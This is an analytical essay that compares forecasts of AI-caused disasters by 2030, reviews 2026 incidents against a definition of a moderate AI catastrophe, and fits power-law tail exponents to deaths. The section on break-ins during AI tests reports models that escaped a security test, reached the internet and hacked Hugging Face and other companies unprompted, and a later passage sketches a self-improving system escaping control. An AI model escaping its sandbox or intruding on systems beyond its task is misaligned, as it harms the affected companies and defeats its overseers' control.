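MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) has the most alarming figures for large disasters by 2030. It is the study behind the widely reported warning about 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk. The researchers used the Delphi method, in which experts answer the same questions over several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing the group's. They recruited experts from 37 countries in 2025, and 214 completed all three rounds. Experts rated only the kinds of risk they knew about, so the number of answers per kind ranges from 34 to 163.

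For each kind of risk, the experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm to show how likely they thought each level was by September 2030. MIT FutureTech, the research group that published the scale, defined the levels for ten types of harm. The table shows three of these types.

| Level | Physical harm | Direct financial loss | Harm to democracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligible | at most minor injuries | under $10,000 | none, or minor violations |
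| Minor | serious injuries but no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | election interference |
| Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | systematic voter suppression |
| Severe | up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | an authoritarian takeover |
| Catastrophic | more than 1 million deaths | $100 billion to over $10 trillion | global collapse of democracy |

The figures of 10% or more for those 18 risks apply to "business as usual", in which nobody takes additional steps to reduce the risk. The highest was 21.5%, for AI with dangerous capabilities such as deception, cyberattack and weapons development. Weapons and cyberattacks came second at 21%, and the concentration of power third at 18%. With practical and affordable precautions, the figure for dangerous capabilities dropped to 12%, but none of the 24 risks fell below 5%.

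These figures are much higher than Samotsvety's, even though their deadline is four years earlier. The definition of catastrophic harm probably explains much of the difference. Besides deaths and financial losses, it includes a "total surveillance state" and a worldwide breakdown of trust. MIT FutureTech told the experts to classify each outcome by the highest level that any type of harm reached. An expert who expected AI to cost the world $100 billion and kill nobody could therefore have put all 100 points on "catastrophic".

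The financial threshold is also easier to reach if gradual losses count. PPC Land quotes a participant who pointed out that if AI put 200 graphic designers on $50,000 a year out of work for a year, the damage would exceed $1 million. The total would be $10 million, which counts as "substantial" on the scale. By the same arithmetic, 2 million people losing a year's work at that salary would cost $100 billion and count as catastrophic. Mass unemployment would be serious, but it is not the sudden disaster that the other forecasters had in mind. The experts may also have disagreed among themselves about whether lost wages are a "direct" loss.

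The study also differs from most of the others in reporting means rather than medians. A few very high answers can pull up a mean. The researchers say their experts disagreed most about the most extreme outcomes, so the medians may well have been lower than the means.

The choice of experts could push the figures up further. The researchers looked for people who work on the risks of AI, accepted some who volunteered, and did not require a record of accurate forecasts. People who specialise in a danger may know more about it, but they may also have chosen the subject because it already worried them. The researchers acknowledge both problems.

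The format may also help explain why every risk got at least 5%, including familiar problems such as AI systems working less well for some groups of people than for others. When people divide 100 points among five boxes, they tend to put a few points in every box, even for outcomes they think are extremely unlikely.

It is tempting to combine the 18 risks. If each had exactly a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe and they were all independent, the chance of at least one would be:

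1 − 0.9¹⁸ ≈ 85%

This is close to the workshop's 80%, but the similarity isn't meaningful because the risks overlap heavily. A single attack with an AI-designed virus could count under several of them, and if one goes badly, others probably will too. The researchers did not ask for the probability of at least one catastrophe, and they warn readers not to infer that it is high.

### Prediction markets and Metaculus

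In early 2025, users of the public forecasting site Metaculus gave an 80% chance that an AI malfunction would cause at least 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage before 2032, and a 25% chance that one would cause at least 1,000 deaths or $200 billion in damage. Both questions exclude disasters in which the AI was following a person's orders or that were caused by human negligence, such as failing to monitor the system.

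The 80% forecast is much higher than the others, most likely because its damage threshold was $1 billion, a hundredth of the threshold in the 2026 panel's question. A fault in widely used software could cost that much in a day without hurting anyone. But Metaculus users also seem to have been more pessimistic than the panel. They gave 25% to a disaster with 1,000 deaths or $200 billion in damage, while the panel's experts gave about 16% to one with only 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by almost the same deadline.

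On Manifold, the play-money market, traders gave a 32% chance to an AI disaster before 2030 that kills a million people or does $100 billion in damage. Unlike the Metaculus questions, this one includes deliberate misuse of AI. Two other Manifold prices are unreliable because they contradict each other. Traders gave a 55% chance to an AI disaster before 2029 that kills at least 1,000 people and a 56% chance to one that kills at least 10,000, even though any disaster that kills 10,000 people also kills 1,000. Fewer than 15 people had traded in each market, so the contradiction could easily go uncorrected.

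### From 50 deaths to a million

The table arranges the main forecasts by the number of deaths a disaster must cause to count. The panel's figures for 2031 are the products calculated above, and the two-disaster row uses the longer forecasts.

| Harm threshold | Forecasters | Deadline | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| None: an official voices concern | 2023 workshop | 2030 | **80%** |
| 50 deaths or $100 billion | 2026 panel, experts | 2031 | about 16% |
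| same | 2026 panel, superforecasters | 2031 | about 18% |
| same | 2026 panel, experts / superforecasters / public | end of 2050 | 62% / 70% / 35% |
| 100 deaths or $1 billion, from a malfunction | Metaculus users | before 2032 | 80% |
| 1,000 deaths or $200 billion, from a malfunction | Metaculus users | before 2032 | 25% |
| 1,000 deaths | Manifold, under 15 traders | before 2029 | 55% |
| 10,000 deaths | Manifold, under 15 traders | before 2029 | 56% |
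| 10,000 deaths or $10 billion in three days | Concerned group / skeptic group | 2030 | 17% / 3% |
| Two disasters, the second with 100,000 deaths or $10 billion | Concerned group / skeptic group | 2030 | 5% / 0.25% |
| 100,000 deaths in a human-caused epidemic | Biology and biosecurity experts | 2028 only | 0.3%, or 1.5% with more capable AI |
| 1 million deaths in one year | Samotsvety | October 2034 | 10% |
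| 1 million deaths or $100 billion | Manifold | before 2030 | 32% |
| 1 million deaths, $100 billion or comparable harm | MIT experts, dangerous capabilities | September 2030 | 21.5% |

Only one question that counts deaths or money has a forecast near 80% for a date around 2030. This Metaculus question has the lowest financial threshold in the table and covers events until the end of 2031. Every other forecast for about 2030 is 32% or lower, except those from two tiny Manifold markets that contradict each other. The workshop's 80% is therefore much easier to read as a prediction of an expensive failure, or of an incident that kills few people but alarms a minister, than as a prediction of thousands of deaths.

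Larger disasters do not always get lower probabilities. The MIT experts gave a higher figure to catastrophic harm than the 2026 panel gave to an event with 50 deaths. If one forecaster had given both figures using the same definition, they would contradict each other, like those on Manifold. Here the gap mostly reflects differences in who answered and what kinds of harm they counted, which can matter as much as the number of deaths.

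## Has a moderate AI catastrophe already happened?

More than three and a half years have passed since the workshop. Whether a moderate AI catastrophe, in the workshop's sense, has happened since then depends mostly on the meaning of "disaster", which Aldred left undefined. At least two happened in 2026 if any alarming incident involving AI counts as a disaster, but none has happened yet if a disaster has to do grave damage and AI has to have caused it.

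### How little it takes to get a statement

The political half of the definition is very easy to satisfy. Suppose 100 people in the five governments hold one of the listed offices, and each has only a 2% chance of expressing concern in public after some mishap with AI. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one of them speaks is:

1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 87%

After two such mishaps, the chance that at least one minister says something is about 98%, assuming they decide independently. In reality, most would leave the subject to the colleague responsible for technology or security, but that colleague is much more likely than 2% to say something.

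Ministers often speak because somebody asks them to. In September 2026 the leader of Britain's Liberal Democrats, Ed Davey, asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, about a newspaper report that the AI company Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the government's testing institute. Burnham agreed that "AI poses risks to our national security", according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*. No disaster had prompted the exchange, but an Anthropic researcher had put the chance that AI would pose a species-ending risk within ten years at more than 10%, and members of parliament wanted the government's view.

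Foreign ministers have been giving speeches about AI since soon after the forecast was published. In July 2023, two months after Aldred published the workshop's results, Britain's foreign secretary, James Cleverly, told the UN Security Council that AI could "enhance or disrupt global strategic stability", according to City AM's *Cleverly calls for global cooperation at first UN Security Council meeting*. A later foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, told the council at a September 2026 meeting that governments could not leave it to AI's makers to "prevent disaster from befalling the world", according to the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Foreign Secretary Address to the UNSC on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). France's foreign minister called for international rules at the same meeting. The next day China's president, Xi Jinping, said at the White House that China and the United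 States had a responsibility to keep AI under human control, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026).

All of these people hold listed offices, but none of their statements count, because no disaster prompted them. Still, ministers who already talk about AI without a disaster will almost certainly talk about it after one. The 80% figure therefore depends very little on the chance that an official will speak, and a great deal on what people accept as a disaster and how large a part AI must play in it.

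The events below can be judged on two readings of the definition. On the strict reading, an event counts only if it did serious damage of the kind people ordinarily call a disaster, AI caused it, and a listed official expresses concern about the event itself. On the loose reading, any alarming incident in which AI played a part counts if a listed official expresses concern about it.

### Grok's sexual images

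Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, is available on Musk's social network, X. In January 2026 it emerged that people were using Grok to digitally undress real people in pictures. X responded by limiting such requests to paying users. Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation.

Keir Starmer, then prime minister, told the House of Commons that the actions of Grok and X were "disgusting" and "shameful", and that turning the tool into a premium service was "horrific" (McShane, *Sir Keir Starmer brands Grok AI deepfakes ‘disgusting and shameful’*). A few days after Ofcom began its investigation, he told parliament that X was acting to comply with British law (ARY News, *UK PM Starmer says X moves to comply with UK law*).

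Starmer and Kendall both held qualifying offices because they were in the cabinet, although Britain's head of state is the monarch, not the prime minister. Starmer's words expressed anger more than worry, but it would be pedantic to disqualify them for that, since a minister who calls something horrific is plainly concerned about it. His words were also about harm that had already happened, unlike the speeches at the UN.

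The harm was real. The radio station Vibe 107.6 reported that one of the people affected, the Labour MP Jess Asato, sued xAI, saying that Grok had created fake pictures of her in a bikini. AI's part in the harm is also fairly clear. Users asked for the images, but Grok produced them, and most of those users probably could not have made convincing ones so easily without it.

The affair is harder to call a disaster. Most people use that word for a sudden event that kills or injures people or destroys a great deal of property, and would call this a scandal or mass abuse. The affair therefore fits the loose reading but not the strict one. Someone who thinks a "disaster" can consist of many separate violations of people's privacy and dignity could reasonably say it fits both.

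### AI models that broke into real systems during tests

In July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers, said that an autonomous AI agent had hacked into its systems. On July 21 OpenAI disclosed that its own models were responsible. According to *OpenAI says AI models went rogue during testing, carried out cyberattack* (Gokmen, 2026), several had escaped from a security test, reached the internet and entered Hugging Face's systems to try to complete the task OpenAI had set them. OpenAI called it an unprecedented cyber incident. Anthropic then found that some of its own models had hacked into the systems of three companies.

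AI's responsibility is clearer here than in any of the other cases, because nobody had told the models to attack these companies. The damage was small by comparison. The models reached a production database at Hugging Face, and the affected companies had to investigate and repair their systems, but there were no reports of deaths or large financial losses. People were mostly alarmed by what the incident implied about future models.

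Officials' responses were surprisingly mild. When a reporter asked President Trump whether the United States would do anything about the hacks, he replied that "it could be", that the government had "a big stake in that" and that "we're looking at it" (indy100, *Trump was asked about AI issues*). This could be read generously as showing some concern. A White House official told Reuters that Trump's technology adviser, Michael Kratsios, had been briefed and was monitoring the situation (CNA, *Trump tech adviser was briefed on OpenAI agent going rogue*), but Aldred's list does not include a technology adviser.

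The sharpest criticism came from people whose statements don't count. Senator Ron Wyden, Representative Greg Casar and Trump's former adviser Steve Bannon attacked the administration's response as weak. The Straits Times' *Trump’s tech ties come under bipartisan fire after AI agents go rogue* reports that they blamed the president's ties to the technology industry, whose companies and executives had given more than $300 million to Trump's 2024 campaign and an allied political fund. A German minister called for Germany to become self-sufficient in AI more quickly, according to The Express Tribune's *German minister urges faster AI self-sufficiency after OpenAI test breach* (2026), but Germany is not a permanent member of the Security Council. If the critics are right about why Trump was restrained, the same incident under a different president could easily have led to an unambiguous statement.

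Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, came closer in a speech that October, after the incidents. Narayan told AI companies to investigate unexpected behaviour and not to release systems whose risks they could not control, as ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* reports. Narayan also said it was "likely, if not inevitable" that Britain would suffer a major cyberattack like a recent one on Australian healthcare. Most of the speech was about future dangers, though the incidents clearly helped prompt it.

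It is also unclear whether Narayan's office counts. Computer Weekly's *Kanishka Narayan takes on AI sovereignty in Burnham cabinet* reports that Narayan has joined the cabinet and will "attend" its meetings. British governments distinguish between full cabinet members and ministers who only attend, and Aldred's footnote doesn't specify whether ministers who only attend count.

The break-ins did too little damage to count as a moderate catastrophe on the strict reading. They probably qualify on the loose reading, but only if Trump's answer amounts to concern or Narayan is considered a cabinet member.

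### An air traffic failure that AI did not cause

On Friday, November 13, 2026, a communications failure forced the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to stop departures from every airport in the United States for nearly five hours. Airlines cancelled more than 18,000 flights, and the failure disrupted travel for more than 1.5 million passengers, according to Hindustan Times' *US could face more serious aviation outages without immediate action, official says* (2026).

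Three days before the failure, the FAA had extended an AI tool to all 22 of its centres for en route traffic. The tool recommends changes to routes and schedules to help flights avoid storms and congestion, and specialists review each recommendation. In October, more than two dozen members of Congress had asked the agency to suspend the tool until they had answers about testing and training. When reporters asked about the tool on the day of the failure, the homeland security secretary, Markwayne Mullin, replied "We're looking at that", Thompson reports in *DHS Chief Says FAA Outage Shows No Sign of Attack*.

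A day later FAA head Bryan Bedford blamed an equipment error and said there was "zero evidence of anything AI-related", according to The Tribune's *"Don't believe so": US Transportation Secy rules out cyberattack in FAA outage*. The FAA had not yet established the exact technical cause. Transportation secretary Sean Duffy has since warned of more failures unless the country modernises its ageing equipment.

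This could be a moderate AI catastrophe by the footnote's wording alone. The disruption was enormous, and two cabinet members spoke about it in public, at least one with evident concern. Under both readings, it is disqualified only because the term "moderate AI catastrophe" implies that AI must play a part.

If investigators had traced the failure to the new tool, this case would have been the best candidate of the five on the strict reading, because AI would have closed a whole country's airspace, at great expense, in a system that people's lives depend on.

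### AI-assisted cyberattacks in autumn 2026

In late November 2026 a cyber attack hit Britain's Department for Work and Pensions, which pays state pensions and most benefits. The department kept making regular payments but took down several online services as a precaution, including those for the state pension and for universal credit, the main benefit for working-age people. The services stayed offline for more than two days, and 600 extra staff went to the telephone helplines, according to LBC's *Cyber attack on DWP was 'AI-enabled', says Burnham*.

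Burnham told a committee of MPs on November 30 that it was a "serious, serious incident", that attackers had used AI tools, and that AI had reached a "tipping point" at which it could begin to cause significant harm. Vanguard's *World at AI 'tipping point', UK PM warns* (2026) also reports that the prime minister urged countries to confront the "huge risks" of advanced models. The remark about a serious incident counts because Burnham belongs to the cabinet and was talking about something that had just happened. The remarks about the tipping point concern the future and would not count on their own.

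It is less certain that AI caused the harm. Burnham inferred from "the speed and nature of the activity" that the attackers had used AI. The government has not named the tools or the attackers, and IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* cautions that the government's assessment is not a completed forensic finding. According to the same article, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre examined the wider rise in such attacks since September and found that the attackers were exploiting weaknesses that were not new. It also found that AI made their attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent but gave them no abilities that ordinary attackers lacked.

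A "but for" test gives a clearer answer for the whole wave of attacks than for any one of them. Without AI, competent hackers might well have got into the pensions department, but they would have been much less likely to attack so many organisations so quickly. According to LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules*, the prime minister told MPs that organisations had reported more AI-assisted attacks to the centre in November than in the previous six months combined.

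The 30-day clause allows people to add these attacks together, including those outside Britain. On the same day as Burnham's hearing, Canada's government said it had detected AI-assisted intruders in its networks over the previous several weeks. They compromised some data, and the defence department had to take down a recruitment website temporarily. CityNews' *Carney says threat of AI-powered cyberattacks will only increase* (2026) reports that the prime minister, Mark Carney, said the threat was "only going to increase". His words do not count because Canada is outside the P5. Gulf News' *AI-assisted hackers target Canadian government, compromising data* also mentions an AI-assisted attack on the European Commission, but that was in October and may fall outside the 30 days.

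Under the loose reading, the November attacks are the clearest moderate AI catastrophe so far. There was a wave of damaging incidents, and the prime minister of a P5 country blamed AI for the most prominent one and was openly worried about it. The attacks fail the strict reading, based on what is known in early December. The pensions department had no evidence that anyone had taken customers' data, though it was still investigating, and a few days without some government websites is more a serious nuisance than a disaster. This verdict could change if investigators find a large theft of data, or if a later attack in the same 30 days does much more damage.

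### Weaknesses in cryptography

On December 5, 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Their researchers found them while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. The companies told the US government first and are not publishing their methods. They said the findings are not an immediate threat to the public.

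US agencies had already issued warnings on December 2. The National Security Agency called the discoveries, together with possible advances in quantum computing, a "significant threat" to systems that protect important information, according to CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*. In a joint statement with two other bodies, the agency added that AI's recent advances did not present "an immediate and widespread threat" to cryptography.

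Many people would find this more alarming than the attack on the pensions department, because banks, hospitals and governments all rely on cryptography. But nobody is known to have used the weaknesses to harm anyone, so there has been no disaster and the case doesn't count on the strict reading. It doesn't count on the loose reading either while only agencies have commented. If the US treasury secretary expressed concern in even one sentence, it would count as a moderate AI catastrophe on that reading, though the danger would be the same.

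### What the two readings do to the 80%

| Event in 2026 | Known harm | Listed official who spoke | Strict reading | Loose reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok's sexual images | abuse of real people's pictures | Starmer, Kendall | no, though arguable | **yes** |
| Break-ins during AI tests | intrusions at several companies | Trump, perhaps Narayan | no | probably |
| US air traffic failure | more than 18,000 cancelled flights | Duffy, Mullin | no, because AI was not involved | no |
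| AI-assisted cyberattacks | services offline for days, some data compromised | Burnham | no | **yes** |
| Weaknesses in cryptography | none known | agencies only | no | only if a minister speaks |

On the loose reading, the forecast event happened by January 2026, about four years before the earlier of the two possible deadlines. The workshop's participants were then right to think it likely, and arguably too cautious. About a hundred officials had roughly seven years to express concern about an AI mishap, so an answer of 95% or more would have been easy to defend. Readers would also learn very little from the forecast about the danger from AI, because a scandal over fake pictures would have fulfilled it.

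On the strict reading the forecast is still open. Suppose the participants meant the end of 2030, which was 7.6 years away, and the danger was the same throughout. An 80% chance over the whole period then implies the following chance of at least one such disaster in the 3.6 years to December 2026:

1 − 0.2^(3.6 / 7.6) ≈ 53%

The absence of a strict disaster so far is therefore only weak evidence against the forecast, which implied roughly even odds of one by now. Someone who believed the 80% and has learned nothing else since should now give about 57% for the remaining four years. If the deadline were the end of 2029, the chance of a disaster by now would have been 58%, and the updated forecast would be 52%. These figures assume a constant danger, which is probably wrong given how sharply AI-assisted attacks increased in the autumn of 2026. A forecaster who expected the danger to grow would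 have put more of the 80% in the later years from the start.

The participants' 80% looks too low under the loose reading. Under a very strict one, it looks far too high compared with the concerned group's 17% for a warning shot. The participants may have pictured something in between, such as the blackmail campaign in the workshop's story. They may also have disagreed about what the question meant. Only five or six people answered, so the median could lie between the answers of those who read the word loosely and those who read it strictly.

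### Definitions that count the harm

Two American states have written numerical definitions into law. California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, applies to companies that develop the most capable AI models. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that such a model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does more than $1 billion in damage to property. The incident must also involve a model doing at least one of the following:

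- giving expert-level help with making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or doing something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it
- evading the control of its developer or user

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with a threshold of 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December, after agreeing on amendments that brought it closer to California's law. Both laws use their definitions to determine which dangers a company must plan for. Neither provides a way to declare that a catastrophe has occurred, but a forecaster could easily turn either definition into a forecasting question.

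None of the five events would meet such a threshold. In the break-in at Hugging Face, models evaded their developer's control and carried out a cyberattack that no human had ordered. That almost exactly matches the conduct described in California's law, and the break-in falls short only because it did too little harm. If people directed the attack on the British pensions department and used AI only to work faster, it would fall outside the law's definition however much damage it did.

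The air traffic failure shows that an ordinary technical fault could reach the financial threshold. A loss of about $670 for each of the 1.5 million passengers would exceed $1 billion. But even if AI had caused the failure, California's definition would probably have excluded most of that loss, because a missed flight is not damage to property.

A death toll does not depend on who is president or on whether a reporter asks the right question, and people who disagree about how dangerous AI is can still agree that an event killed 60 people. Harm thresholds also make it less likely that a minor mishap will count as a catastrophe, and they let forecasters compare AI with earthquakes, wars or epidemics.

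Deaths and property damage are poor measures of harm that is hard to count. The Grok affair would score close to zero on both, although it plainly hurt people. The MIT study of 272 experts also counted "civilizational-scale intangible impacts", as quoted in Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe*, but this brings back the vagueness that numbers are supposed to remove. Counting also leaves out near misses, such as a model that escapes a test without hurting anyone, or a discovery that threatens the world's cryptography if companies replace the vulnerable systems in time.

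Financial losses can take months to estimate, and people may argue for years about how much of the damage AI caused. The political trigger can be checked much sooner. Burnham spoke within days of the attack on the pensions department, long before anyone could have estimated the losses.

The political trigger also suited a workshop about policy, because a minister's public concern is an early sign that a government is paying attention. But the trigger is a poor measure of severity. Forecasters can raise a harm threshold step by step from 50 deaths to 800 million and see how quickly the probability falls, but the workshop's 80% doesn't correspond to any particular death toll.

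## How much of the gap follows from the size of the disaster?

Almost every global catastrophe would also count as a moderate one, so a forecaster who gives 80% to a moderate catastrophe can't consistently give much more than 80% to a global one. Any lower probability would be consistent, whether 60% or one in a million. The overlap therefore explains why the 2% is the smaller figure, but not why it is forty times smaller.

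### One future in 40

If every global catastrophe is also a moderate one, the two medians together give the chance that a future with a moderate catastrophe also contains a global one:

2% ÷ 80% = 2.5%

The workshop's forecasts put the chance of at least one moderate catastrophe by 2030 at 80%, and the chance of a global one at 2%. On these figures, one in 40 futures with a moderate catastrophe would also include a global one. This ratio is rough because each figure is the median of a handful of answers.

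The exception is a catastrophe so sudden that no official comments on it. The fourth story that Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute wrote for the workshop, about a self-improving system that escapes control, comes close to this. A company starts the work in secret, and only a brief conflict with another AI system comes before human extinction. A minister might comment on the conflict, but only if somebody in government noticed it in time. If 10 of the 20 global catastrophes happened without official comment and nothing smaller came before those 10, only about one in 80 of the futures with a moderate catastrophe would also include a global one.

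A probability of 80% also hides how many disasters the forecaster expects. The chance of at least one event can't exceed 100%, however many there are. If disasters happen independently of each other, their number follows what statisticians call a Poisson distribution, and the chance of none at all is e^(−N), where N is the expected number. The workshop's forecast leaves a 20% chance of none, so:

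N = −ln(0.2) ≈ 1.6

On this assumption, an 80% probability means an average of about 1.6 moderate catastrophes by 2030, with a 32% chance of exactly one and a 48% chance of two or more. A 2% probability means an average of about 0.02 global catastrophes. The forecasts therefore imply about 80 moderate catastrophes for every global one, twice the 40 to 1 ratio of the probabilities.

Disasters are independent if one doesn't change the probability of the next. Clauset (2019), in *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*, found that the timing of 95 wars between countries from 1823 to 2003 fits a Poisson process, in which events are independent, with a new war every 1.9 years on average. AI disasters may be less independent, because attackers copy each other and many companies rely on the same few models. If disasters are independent, an 80% chance of at least one implies an average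 of 1.6. If they come in clusters, the average is higher, because a future with one disaster will often have several.

### How fast the probability falls

Researchers who study wars, earthquakes and other disasters often describe their sizes with a power law. The probability that an event kills at least x people is then proportional to

x^(−a)

where a is the tail exponent. Each tenfold increase in deaths divides the probability by 10^a. With an exponent of 1, a disaster that kills ten times as many people is ten times rarer. With an exponent of 0.5, it is only about three times rarer. The ratio is the same between 100 and 1,000 deaths as between 10 million and 100 million.

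Many quantities, including city populations, follow a power law at least roughly, but people's heights do not. If Americans' heights followed a power law with the same average as now, Clauset writes, about 180 million people would be 17 centimetres tall and one would be as tall as the Empire State Building.

Two forecasts for different death tolls are enough to calculate the exponent. The lower threshold here is the 10,000 deaths of a warning shot in the 2023 adversarial collaboration, and the upper one is the 800 million of a global catastrophe, which is 80,000 times as many. The concerned group gave the warning shot 17%, and the workshop gave the global catastrophe 2%:

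a = ln(17 ÷ 2) ÷ ln(80,000) ≈ 0.19

Using the 0.35% from the 2022 tournament's AI experts instead of the workshop's 2% gives an exponent of about 0.34. Using the skeptic group's 3% and the tournament superforecasters' 0.01% gives about 0.5.

These exponents are illustrative, because each one combines answers from different groups. The last pair is the most coherent, since nine of the 11 skeptics were superforecasters who had taken part in the tournament. A disaster could also count as a warning shot by causing $10 billion in damage, so the concerned group's probability of 10,000 deaths alone must have been lower than 17%. If only a third of the 17% came from disasters that deadly, the exponent would drop from 0.19 to 0.09. The three-day limit excludes most epidemics, so removing it would raise the exponent.

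The same experts answered both questions in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 panel, so their forecasts can serve as a check. They put the probability of an event with 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2031 at about 16%. For a global catastrophe by 2030, they gave 0.08% if AI progress is slow and 1% if it is rapid. The death threshold for the global catastrophe is 16 million times higher, which gives an exponent between 0.17 and 0.32. The panel's probabilities therefore fall with the death toll about as slowly as those in the pairs with 17%, although the experts were much less worried about a global catastrophe than the workshop was.

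The 17% also splits the workshop's fortyfold gap into two factors. The probability falls by a factor of 4.7 from the workshop's moderate catastrophe to a warning shot, and by a further factor of 8.5 from a warning shot to a global catastrophe. On this rough division, slightly less than half of the gap (on a logarithmic scale) arises before the death toll reaches 10,000. The rest is a difference in size, but this first part also reflects a difference in definition, because the moderate catastrophe is defined by a minister's worry and the warning shot by a count of harm.

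### The record of wars, terrorism and epidemics

History provides something to compare these exponents with, but statisticians don't all publish the same number. Many give a density exponent, which describes how common events of almost exactly size x are. A tail exponent describes how common events of size x or larger are. As Clauset and Woodard (2012), in *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*, show, adding up all the sizes from x upwards lowers the exponent by one:

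tail exponent = density exponent − 1

For the 51 wars between countries with at least 7,061 battle deaths, Clauset's density exponent is 1.53, so the tail exponent is 0.53. Other researchers' estimates for whole wars imply tail exponents of about 0.5 to 0.7, according to *Toward a Unified Understanding of Casualty Distributions in Human Conflict* (2019). Terrorist attacks get rarer much faster as the death toll rises. Clauset and Woodard use a density exponent of 2.4 for attacks with ten or more deaths, so the tail exponent is 1.4.

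Cirillo and Taleb (2020), in *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases*, studied 72 epidemics, from the plague of Athens in 429 BC to COVID-19. They report the inverse of the tail exponent as 1.62, so the exponent is about 0.62. One standard error either way gives a wide range, from 0.47 to 0.91.

The table shows how much rarer a disaster with 800 million deaths is than one with 10,000 deaths under each exponent. Cirillo and Taleb fitted the pattern for epidemics only to those with more than about 200,000 deaths, so the epidemics row assumes that it also holds for smaller ones.

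| Basis | Tail exponent | 800 million deaths are rarer than 10,000 by a factor of |
|---|---|---|
| Concerned group's 17%, workshop's 2% | 0.19 | 8.5 |
| Concerned group's 17%, tournament AI experts' 0.35% | 0.34 | 49 |
| Skeptic group's 3%, tournament superforecasters' 0.01% | 0.5 | 300 |
| Wars between countries | 0.53 | about 400 |
| Epidemics | 0.62 | about 1,100 |
| Terrorist attacks | 1.4 | about 7 million |

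If AI disasters followed the pattern of wars, a 17% chance of 10,000 deaths would imply about a 0.04% chance of 800 million, nearly fifty times lower than the workshop's figure. With the exponent for terrorism, the chance would be about one in 43 million. The skeptics' 3% would imply 0.008% under the pattern of wars, close to the superforecasters' 0.01%.

Size alone could therefore easily produce a fortyfold gap. The gap is surprisingly small, so the question is why the workshop's participants gave a global catastrophe a probability as high as 2%.

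Treating AI disasters as a mixture, in which some resemble wars and others resemble epidemics or terrorist attacks, doesn't explain why the two forecasts are so close. As disasters get larger, the probability of a mixture can't fall more slowly than that of its slowest-falling component. Even the exponent of 0.41 that *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* (Millett and Snyder-Beattie, 2017) uses for wars makes the larger disaster about 100 times rarer, while the forecasts of 17% and 2% make it only 8.5 times rarer.

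### How far the historical pattern reaches

All these comparisons extend a pattern far beyond the events that established it. The deadliest war in Clauset's data is the Second World War, with 16.6 million battle deaths, about a fiftieth of the threshold for a global catastrophe. Clauset calculated that if the pattern held, the median wait for a war with a billion battle deaths would be 1,339 years. But in the Nautilus interview *Why Our Postwar Long Peace Is Fragile*, Clauset warned against using such figures as predictions. Clauset argued that the pattern can't have held for all of human history, because a war that size would probably have happened by now.

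The power law may also be the wrong curve. *Scientific comment on "Tail risk of contagious diseases"* (2020) reanalyses the same 72 epidemics and finds that distributions with thinner tails could fit them equally well. Clauset and Woodard had a similar difficulty choosing a curve for terrorism. Assuming about 2,000 deadly attacks a year, they estimated the chance of an attack between 2012 and 2021 as deadly as the one in New York on September 11, 2001. The power law gave 46%, and two other curves gave 31% and 19%. The estimates would differ much more for a disaster thousands of times larger.

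A disaster also can't kill more people than are alive. An ordinary power law gives some probability to 20 billion deaths, so the true curve has to bend down as the death toll approaches the whole population. Cirillo and Taleb correct for this with a formula that increases each death toll according to how close it comes to the limit. In a world of 8 billion people, 800 million deaths become about 843 million, so the correction is small for a disaster that kills a tenth of humanity, though it would be large for extinction.

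With the thinner tails and the population limit, very large disasters are rarer than under a simple power law. Neither helps reconcile the workshop's 2% with the historical record.

New technology is the strongest reason to expect worse disasters than the historical record suggests. Millett and Snyder-Beattie extended power laws to attacks and wars with more than 5 billion deaths, but they called the method naive. They warned that past attacks don't reflect the main future danger, which is technology that could let many more people build advanced biological weapons. AI could change the pattern in the same way, by making every kind of disaster more common or by making the largest ones possible for the first time.

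### One continuous scale or two processes

A forecaster whose probabilities fall as slowly as the workshop's probably doesn't expect a global catastrophe to be an ordinary accident that grew. If ordinary AI disasters follow the pattern of wars and the concerned group's 17% is right, those disasters contribute about 0.04 percentage points to the 2%, and 98% of that forecast must come from something else. So must nearly nine-tenths of the 0.35% from the tournament's AI experts. If the skeptics' 3% is right instead, hardly any of the superforecasters' 0.01% has to come from something else.

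The obvious candidate is loss of control over very capable AI. *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (2016) describes one route, in which people build a system that can improve itself, it becomes far more capable than they are, and it eventually uses a decisive advantage over humanity to cause a catastrophe. This route doesn't require a smaller disaster first. The system may kill nobody if people keep control of it, but if they lose control, the death toll could pass both 10,000 and 800 million in the same week. The probability of passing 800 million deaths would then be almost as high as the probability of passing 10,000.

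At least one forecaster, a member of Samotsvety, explicitly combined two processes, giving a million deaths from AI a 70% chance with superintelligence and a 20% chance without it.

Good evidence supports the opposite view, that small and large disasters belong on one scale. Although the September 11 attack on New York killed nearly six times as many people as the next deadliest terrorist attack on record, Clauset and Woodard estimate that the pattern of other attacks gave an 11% to 35% chance of at least one that large between 1968 and 2007. Clauset, Young and Gleditsch (2007) had already argued in *On the Frequency of Severe Terrorist Events* that severe attacks need no special explanation.

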